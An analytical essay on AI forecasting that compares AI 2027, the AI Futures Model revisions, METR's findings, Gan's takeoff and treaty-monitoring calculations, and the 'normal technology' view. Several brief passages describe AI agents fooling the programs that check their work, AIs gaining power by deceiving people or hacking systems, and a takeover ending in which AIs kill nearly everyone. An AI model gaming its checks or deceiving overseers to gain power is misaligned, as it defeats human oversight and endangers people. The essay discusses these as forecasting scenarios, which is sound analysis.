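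The intervals are so wide because the 19 years are extrapolated from a guess about the previous gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that reaching an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes about ten years of research in total, at the 2025 rate, and that reaching a SAR takes five more. Total research then has to grow 1.5-fold, from 10 to 15 years. The gap from SAR to SIAR is by definition twice as large, measured in doublings, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, which is about 19 years beyond the SAR. But the guess of five years has a range of 1 to 25. The gap from SAR to SIAR would take 2.3 years of human work if the previous gap took 1 year, and nearly 400 if it took 25.

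For the last gap, the interval for human-only work runs from 2.4 to a million years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. Their 80% interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of one year for the gap between SAR and SIAR, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, but their interval was only 0.1 to 2.1 years.

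Much of the disagreement with other modellers concerns r, the number of times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed supply of chips. *AI 2027*'s estimates imply an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, while Erdil and Barnett, two critics at Epoch AI, think r is probably near or below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new methods need to match old AIs, which misses abilities that the old methods might never have reached with any amount of compute. Their point is reasonable, but such gains are harder to measure, as they concede, so it does little to show that r is 4 rather than 2.

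### titotal's critique of the starting date

The team published a separate timelines model to forecast the supplement's starting date. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AIs would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work at an AI company.

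In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of this model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers it point by point. The main dispute is about superexponential growth, in which the time horizon doubles faster and faster even before AI speeds up any research. The original model gave this about a 45% chance. In its superexponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so even a horizon of one nanosecond in 2025 would have become infinite on the same day.

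titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. With different assumptions about which data to trust, titotal could draw curves that put superhuman coders less than a year away, ten years away or never. The AI Futures Project agrees with this part of the critique.

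In another test, titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress had become about two thirds faster since 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The discrepancy came largely from a bug in how the code calculated the speedup between present AIs and a superhuman coder. The team paid titotal $500, and fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. Combined with a few of the team's own corrections and some from another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

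The team calls such corrections normal in a young field. But the corrections still support titotal's complaint that the model looked more rigorous than it was, since fixing mistakes moved its answer by more than two years. Lifland hadn't taken the output at face value, and his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The team still defends superexponential growth and now thinks it should have given it a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential trend can't reach an infinite horizon with a finite amount of effective compute, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, partly because the two sides define the term differently. The team measures a task by how long humans take, so an AI needs only to match humans at everything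 they can do to have an infinite horizon. People who think of the horizon as a measure of intrinsic difficulty reply that some tasks will always be too hard.

Even with the team's definition, the argument doesn't show when the curve bends upwards, which could be at tasks that take a day or at tasks that take a century. A second argument helps a little more. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, so later doublings should be easier. But neither argument leads to the figure of 10%, and the choice of curve can outweigh most other evidence. In a later model, when Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other estimates, his date for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from 2029 to 2034.

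titotal advised people not to base life decisions on models like this and to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is implicitly betting on how long lawyers will be in demand, and a rough model adjusted by intuition is better than intuition alone. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a plan that works under extreme uncertainty also has to work if AGI comes early.

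### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It simulates a leading company's progress in three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's trend as effective compute grows, until it reaches a horizon that the forecaster thinks would correspond to an AC. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for superexponential growth and for the help that AIs already give to research.
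2. **Automating research taste.** The company now has all the coding it needs, and its experiments and choice of directions limit progress. The time to a SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' taste is when coding becomes automated, and how quickly it improves.
3. **Self-improvement.** AIs do all the research, and the model follows them through the higher tiers towards the limits of intelligence. Some simulations go from a SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, progress fizzles out until the company gets more compute.

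The fastest takeoffs usually need a "taste-only singularity", in which successive doublings of the AI speedup would get shorter through better research taste, even without more compute or better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling lets the AIs learn twice as much from every experiment. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.4/2 = 0.7 times as long. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long.

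If the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. At a ratio of 1.2, they take 13 years. The original *AI 2027* model had a ratio of about 0.7. With Lifland's median estimates, the new model has a ratio of 1.2, so there is no taste-only singularity in the median case. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the old model. Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so takeoffs in the model are faster than these ratios suggest.

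The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how fast research taste improves. The team based this estimate on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on other measures, which is better than working backwards from a guess about human-only years. The estimate is still indirect, because skill at choosing experiments could easily improve faster or slower than other skills.

Forecasters then adjust the model's output. For the time from an AC to superintelligence, Lifland raised the chance of less than one year from 26% to 30%, and of less than three years from 43% to 60%. He did this mainly because the model leaves out AIs' help in designing and making chips. But he moved the median arrival of an AC later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

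### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the two authors' median dates for an AC after each update, until the November update changed the focus to a SAR.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | Remodelling |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Evidence, plus a lower bar for an AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and some new evidence |
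| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | Evidence |

The December revision is the clearest case of a forecast changing because the forecasters changed their model. With Lifland's median estimates and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon model put a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

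- AIs speed up research less before they reach the superhuman coder, which adds two years.
- Compute and staff grow more slowly, which adds one year.
- Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, which adds one year.
- Updated estimates, mostly about the time horizon, add one year.

Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons at an 80% success rate growing more slowly than the team had expected. The largest item included the bug that titotal found and a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, even as the easy ideas ran out.

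The forecast dates therefore moved five years later in eight months mostly because the forecasters corrected their calculation. Newspaper readers who saw the later dates as a sign that AI was slowing down misunderstood most of the change.

In April 2026, the forecast dates moved back towards the present, mostly because of new data. METR had published a new version of its time horizons, and recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and colleagues had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had also cut the horizon required for an AC to a third of his earlier figure, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His forecast moved earlier by roughly a year and a half in total. Up to about a third of that change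 came from his judgment about what the measurements mean, and most of the rest came from the measurements themselves.

The direction of the revision shouldn't have surprised Kokotajlo. In December, he wrote that private information pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates and that he expected his next revision to go that way. He left his median unchanged, although a forecaster who expects to move in a particular direction usually has a reason to move at once.

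The August update added two ways to estimate when an AC would arrive, one by extending coding uplift and the other by extending the leading AI company's revenue. The simple version of the uplift method needs only the current uplift, the uplift at an AC, and the time the extra speed (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Lifland and colleagues illustrate it with Kokotajlo's numbers: a current uplift of 2, meaning AI makes engineers twice as fast, a guess of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. It would take 17 months if the extra speed doubled every four months, and over two years if it doubled every six.

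All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors might have subconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his estimates. The same people picked the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

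In August, the authors also changed the model to account for a company having to train a new AI before it benefits from better training methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to expect taste to improve faster. The authors also specified that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some had already assumed this, but others may have allowed for government action, so small differences between the August dates and earlier ones don't mean much.

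The medians also don't show how much the authors disagree about late dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of 2050.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, all of them thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave TED-AI, the tier that matches top human experts, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

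The update rests on several calculations:

| Method | Predicted date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to the software speedup | July or December 2027 |
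| Use the AI Futures Model, but keep only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The methods depend heavily on evidence about one company, so a serious mistake in that evidence would undermine their agreement.

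In the last method, the group runs many simulations with different assumptions and discards those that don't match the 1.7-fold speedup it inferred from METR's report. The dates get later if it also requires the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because simulations that reach 1.7 by November usually don't grow at the rate implied by a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in that time.

Very few of the August simulations pass the filter. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't refute the model, but it should lower confidence in it. Someone who in August had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in a rival that gave the same event a 30% chance should have had about 35% confidence in the model after the event happened.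 The model also missed on a forecast only three months ahead, which is a bad sign for its forecasts of the 2030s.

The measurement might be wrong instead. METR's range for the overall acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3, and a value near the bottom would have been much less unlikely under the model. Even if 1.7 is right, the filtered forecast assumes that the model has the right structure and that the real world has unusual parameters. If the structure is wrong, the few simulations that match November's speedup might match it for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch in both the parameters and the structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

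One possible cause is the remodelling of December 2025. Its largest change, which shifted the forecast by two years, was to assume a smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated. The model now seems to have underestimated that speedup. The 1.7-fold speedup is ahead of even the schedule in *AI 2027*, so the cruder original model was closer on this point. That may have been partly luck, since a bug that inflated its early speedups could have offset another error.

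The new evidence also affects forecasts of takeoff speed. In the December version of the model, early arrival is correlated with fast takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doubling times that shorten faster than in the old *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this correlation was right, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips and could be extremely fast. He also expected little evidence about takeoff speeds during 2026, but METR's report arrived in November.

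*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) assesses how much the report shows about takeoff by splitting the feedback loop into three links: more capable AIs supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AIs. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger. He thinks the second is only slightly stronger, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He therefore updates strongly towards earlier full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards progress that keeps accelerating afterwards. Cotra describes the less cautious reading, in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence follows within a year.

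Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, though he thinks many of them are only catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises two objections. The first is that growth in compute for experiments, as distinct from training compute, probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, AI deserves less of the credit, and the 1.7 is too high. The second is that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas many people who forecast later dates doubt the step from a SAR to TED-AI. They expect AIs to need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow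 to collect, but the AI Futures Model treats this step as more of the same research. METR's report therefore gives these people little reason to change their minds, even if they accept that a SAR could arrive in 2027.

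## A fast and a slow path compared

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from the same group and use similar tiers, so they are the easiest scenarios to compare. *AI 2040* describes two paths. On the default path, nobody slows the companies down, while in Plan A the United States and China negotiate a slowdown.

In the table, "inferred" marks an entry worked out from other dates or figures. The other entries are stated directly. A dash means the comparison has no figure, though the scenario may have one.

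| | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | *AI 2040*, default path | *AI 2040*, Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding automated | March 2027 | Early 2030 | Between 2030 and 2035 (inferred) |
| AI research automated (SAR) | August 2027 | 2030 | Between 2030 and 2035 (inferred) |
| Top-expert level at nearly everything (TED-AI) | October or November 2027 (inferred) | Late 2030 (inferred) | 2035 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2030 or early 2031 | 2040 |
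| Automated coding to ASI | 9 months | About 1 year (inferred) | 5 to 10 years (inferred) |
| TED-AI to ASI | 1 to 2 months (inferred) | 2 months | About 5 years (inferred) |
| Copies | 200,000 in March, 300,000 in September | — | Millions to billions at top-expert level |
| Thinking speed | 30× human in March, 50× in September | — | — |
| Progress multiplier | 4 in March, 10 in June, about 50 in September | — | — |

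The default path is roughly *AI 2027* moved three years later. Getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, compared with nine months in *AI 2027*, a small difference given how uncertain both figures are. A reader who finds the 2030 scenario more believable therefore disagrees with *AI 2027* mainly about when takeoff starts. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he considered even 2030 a bit late.

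Plan A is slow in a different way, with its AIs staying at the level of top human experts for about five years, compared with two months on the default path. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the two-month figure from the scenario. The scenario uses it to argue against publishing the weights of the best models, because a secret project that started with a copy of a TED-AI could reach superintelligence before other countries had agreed on what to do.

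The slow path also has far more AIs. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as deploying "millions to billions" of AIs at the level of top human geniuses, while OpenBrain, on the fast path, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Plan A's world has had several more years to build chips by the time it reaches this tier. The extra chips help with safety research, but they also make a breach of the agreement more dangerous, because a country could turn them all to AI research. In *AI 2040*, China therefore builds its new datacenters in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could seize them or force their destruction.

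A progress multiplier would be a poor guide to the dates in Plan A, because the two countries set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. If AIs could make research 100 times as fast but the ceiling allowed only twice the old pace, they would improve only twice as fast as before. A forecast based only on the multiplier would predict superintelligence far too early.

### Slow and fast futures for 2030

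The OECD and British scenarios describe the world in 2030, while those from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) describe events year by year. None uses the AI Futures Project's tiers, so readers have to infer most of the comparison from the scenarios' descriptions.

| Source | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | "Progress Stalls": AIs still need detailed prompting and review. Below an Automated Coder (inferred) | Progress accelerates: human level or beyond (inferred) |
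| Government Office for Science | "Slow Burn": AIs are substantially better than in 2026, but progress slows after 2028. Tier unclear | "Take-Off": AIs outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. About TED-AI (inferred) |
| CFG | "Plateau": useful but narrow AIs, no general intelligence. Below an Automated Coder (inferred) | "Take-off": AIs make research at least three times as fast (inferred) |

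The British "Take-Off" scenario and the default path of *AI 2040* reach about the same capability tier in 2030. But the British office chose to set all its scenarios in 2030, so the agreement is weak evidence for that date.

"Plateau" never reaches the higher tiers, whereas Plan A passes every tier, only later. In this scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. By 2027, progress is mainly in smaller, cheaper models adapted to particular languages and communities. "Slow" AI progress can therefore mean a late start, long gaps between tiers or a low ceiling. A government has reason to prepare for superintelligence if it expects a late start, but not if it expects a low ceiling.

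Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, published a slow and a fast scenario in *Are We on the Brink of AGI?* (2025). In the slow one, AIs keep improving at problems with clear right answers, but this doesn't help them much with messier work. In the fast one, the improvement carries over to other work, and AIs speed up AI research. The two paths could look the same on mathematics and coding benchmarks for years. Telling them apart would require checking whether AIs can take over whole jobs, which the tiers are meant to measure.

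### How much time a slower takeoff adds

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an 18-month takeoff from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, then repeats the calculation for 36 months. The 18-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it "for the sake of example". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls the same figure an estimate, which makes it sound firmer than it was. The figure is still reasonable, since the medians in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. The individual forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

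Gan puts capability on an index from 0, at the Automated Coder, to 1, at TED-AI. The speed of progress depends on two things:

- **Compute.** It doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Growing compute alone therefore doubles the pace every year.
- **The AIs' help.** With the same compute, research at TED-AI is ten times as fast as at the Automated Coder. Halfway along the index, it is √10, or about 3.2, times as fast.

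If the whole takeoff lasts T months, the AIs reach a point F on the index after

months = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(T/12) − 1) × (1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.9]

For T = 18 and F = 0.5, this gives 15.1 months, so the first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The table uses the same formula to show how many months remain before TED-AI. In its last column, compute doubles only once a year.

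| Position on the index | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff with slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| A quarter of the way | 7.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| Halfway | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Lengthening a takeoff from 18 to 36 months adds more than 14 months to the first quarter of the capability scale but only about five weeks to the second half. The slower takeoff starts at about a quarter of the faster one's speed, but compute keeps growing. By the end, there is so much more compute that the slower takeoff is only about 26% slower.

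Suppose a government needs six months to agree on an emergency rule and enforce it. To finish before TED-AI arrives, it has to start when the AIs are 29% of the way along the index in the 18-month takeoff, and 40% of the way in the 36-month one. At both points, the AIs are still closer to an Automated Coder than to TED-AI. The government gets the full extra year and a half of the slower takeoff if it starts as soon as it sees an Automated Coder, but little of it if it waits for more alarming AIs.

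The cause of slow progress also affects which stages take longer. A chip shortage lengthens the late stages as much as the early ones, as the last column shows, while research that is harder at first adds time mostly to the early stages.

These results depend on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes the tenfold increase in research speed, but some speedup is hard to avoid in any model where AIs do more and more of the research. Even with no growth in compute, the tenfold increase would leave only 4.3 months of an 18-month takeoff for the second half.

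Rules that slow AI companies down have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving their AIs. In Gan's model, the company would otherwise use half its compute to improve its AIs. Cutting that share to 5% lengthens the takeoff from 18 to about 33 months, but the second half grows only from 2.9 to 4.0 months. The AI Futures Project recognizes this weakness and says it would rather slow progress late, when the risks are greater and smarter AIs can help with safety research.

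One of its alternatives would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This causes little delay at first, when a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, but more as progress speeds up and older models fall further behind. The rule therefore has its largest effect in the fastest takeoffs, and people who expect a slow takeoff have less reason to oppose it.

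The late months matter even more if the danger grows with capability. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, and assumes that three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the second half of the index. Under these assumptions, most of the danger on the 18-month path comes in less than three months. Both numbers are assumed, so they illustrate why the timing matters but are not evidence of how dangerous the takeoff would be.

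### Time to respond to a rival

Governments may also have to react to each other. Gan assumes that one country leads and another is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. Once it catches up, it has to rely on its own research, which is much slower.

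If both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower overtakes it. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme can move faster the later it starts. After one year of the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months, and after two years it takes 5.7 months, compared with 5.8 in the 36-month takeoff. A slower takeoff gives the leader almost no extra time, partly because Gan sets the initial catch-up time to 12 months in both versions.

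Whether this is enough time depends on how well each country can monitor the other. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. If the rival detects the advance in time, both countries return to a race and get 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperation.

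Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. With Gan's costs, they can afford enough monitoring to detect cheating an average of 18 months after it starts. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32% after 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, or 19.1 months with the slower takeoff. After that, the countries can't sustain the agreement on these terms. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last for 31.8 months.

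The payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. But the calculation raises a problem for Plan A's five-year pause, because the time available to catch a cheat shrinks even if both sides' AIs stay the same. Plan A partly addresses this by having inspectors control where the chips go. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's cheat, by contrast, restarts its whole research programme. The length of a safe pause therefore depends much more on whether inspectors can find the chips than on whether the takeoff would have taken 18 months or 36.

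### What the scale leaves out

The capability scale is useful for comparing the order in which tiers arrive, the gaps between them and the time people have to react. But it is a poor guide to daily life, because two worlds at the same tier can have very different labour markets. In *AI 2027*, AIs reach the top-expert tier within months of automating coding, before most of the economy has had much time to change. In Plan A, they reach it after years of regulated growth. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

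Part of the difference arises because TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks, while an economy can't double every year without a huge number of new factories, power plants and robots. If robots turned out to be much harder to build than Plan A assumes, economic growth could be far lower even if the dates on the capability scale stayed the same.

The Government Office for Science's scenario scores show how much can vary besides the capability tier. "Take-Off" scores high on capability and labour displacement but badly on security, cooperation and the distribution of AI. Plan A reaches about the same tier with close cooperation between governments and wide access to AI. The tier alone leaves out most of what makes one world better than the other.

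The capability scale also leaves out safety. It doesn't measure what AIs are trying to do or whether anyone could stop them. The two endings of *AI 2027* start with the same AI at the same tier, but in one of them the AIs kill nearly everyone.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see these omissions as a reason to watch something other than capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal, but over decades. A Carnegie Endowment chart of the debate about AI and jobs lists them among "the patient", along with the economist Daron Acemoglu.

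Inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organizations to use those products are separate steps. A new model may take months to train, but a hospital that wants to use it has to buy a product, retrain its staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. The date an AI reaches a given capability tier may therefore be a poor guide to when it will affect most people's lives.

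Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI may be very good at planning, but it can't move money or run a power station unless somebody gives it access. They think people should focus on limiting that access and making society more resilient. They expect much of human work to shift towards supervising AIs, and they doubt that AIs will become vastly better than trained people at everything. Political events, for example, may be so unpredictable that even a much more intelligent forecaster could do only slightly better.

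*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a related objection to *AI 2040* from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't. Two people who disagree about this could agree on every date in the first table and still expect very different futures.

Plan A supports the distinction between capability and power. Its top-expert AIs stay in guarded datacenters, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 reaches a comparable level while running most of its company's research. A comparison of the two paths would be more useful with a row for what the AIs are allowed to do without approval.

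But the argument about slow adoption is weaker inside AI companies. To use Agent-4, OpenBrain has to change only its own research, and it has the skills and a strong incentive to do so. It doesn't have to persuade hospitals or retrain a nation's workers. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, which suggests that this kind of adoption can be quick. If AIs then gained power by deceiving people or breaking into computer systems, everyone else's limits on their access would matter less. The capability scale is more useful for tracking this danger than for predicting when an ordinary business will change.

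In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until what they call strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about whether and how soon that will happen. They agreed that it might not happen this decade, though the AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier since then.

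Both sides also expected AIs to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some mundane tasks, so new benchmark records need not change either side's mind. The "normal technology" side would find it harder to explain evidence that AIs are replacing whole teams of researchers, and the *AI 2027* side would find it harder to explain years of excellent scores with little effect on research.

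The two groups also agree on much of the policy response. They want AI companies to be more transparent, and they oppose giving today's AIs control of critical systems, since nobody has solved how to align AIs with human goals. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AIs rapidly improve each other out of public view, would be bad, and that governments should build the capacity to detect one. Even officials who expect the rest of the economy to change slowly would therefore need to know what tier of work the AIs inside a company can do and how much they are speeding up its research.

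## How AI 2027 has fared so far

A scenario can be right or wrong about what happens, when it happens, and why. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 is a good hacker by late 2025 because the training that teaches it to code and browse the web also teaches it to break into computers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security team attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The scenario was therefore right about what happened and why, but its date was a few months too early.

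Another case matches less well. In the story, the American government threatens to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to pool AI companies' resources. The Pentagon did threaten Anthropic with the act, but it wanted the company to remove safety guardrails. FutureSearch lists this as a parallel, although the purpose differs. Someone using the story to predict what the government will do next needs the purpose to be right too.

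Causes are hard to grade and dates are much easier, so most gradings of *AI 2027* are about speed.

### The pace ratio

The pace ratio is the speed of real progress divided by the speed a scenario predicted. A ratio of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. If a score starts at S, the scenario predicts P by some date, and the real score on that date is A, then

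pace ratio = (A − S) / (P − S)

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is 2.5/13, or about 0.19. Comparing only the final scores would be misleading, because the actual score was 88% of the predicted one, and it would have been 85% of it with no improvement at all.

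Counting doublings makes more sense for revenue, compute and time horizons, which grow by repeated doubling. If a scenario predicts that revenue will grow from $5 billion to $20 billion, and actual revenue reaches $10 billion, it has doubled once instead of twice. The ratio is then 0.5, whereas the formula above would give 0.33.

The ratio can also change a lot with the date of the check. By the end of 2025, the best SWE-bench score was 81%, a gain of nine points in nine months. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points in five months, and the later check raises the ratio from 0.19 to 0.38. A grade based on one benchmark and one date therefore partly reflects when companies released their models.

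### The authors' grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions against events up to the end of 2025. It concluded that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon for coding, at 80% success | A path leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to one version of the path, behind another | 1.04 or 0.66 |
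| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| AI's speedup of software research | Growth from the level the authors assumed for early 2025 | Only about that level by the end of 2025 | Far behind |
| Compute | Rapid growth, including much larger training runs | Growth on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

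OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. It took six or seven months to reach $500 billion instead of the scenario's two or three, so the ratio of predicted to actual time is about 0.3 to 0.5. But a private company's official valuation changes only when it sells shares, so a funding round a few months earlier would have raised the ratio without any change in the technology.

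The low score for research speedup is easy to misread because the authors later decided that they had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. They wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. By the end of 2025, they thought the speedup had only just reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

Suppose the AI Futures Project had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in April and predicted 1.3 times by December, but now thinks the actual change was from 1.0 to 1.1. There was no progress relative to the original starting point, but relative to the corrected one, the speedup grew by 0.1 instead of 0.2, half the predicted pace. In a reply to readers, the project suggested that its method was arguably too harsh here. It probably was too harsh as a measure of how fast things are changing, but the error in the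 starting level still matters for predicting when AI will speed up research by a given amount.

Progress may have sped up since the end of 2025, when the period covered by this grading ends. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected.

### Why the average could have been 84%

The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its results. It averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

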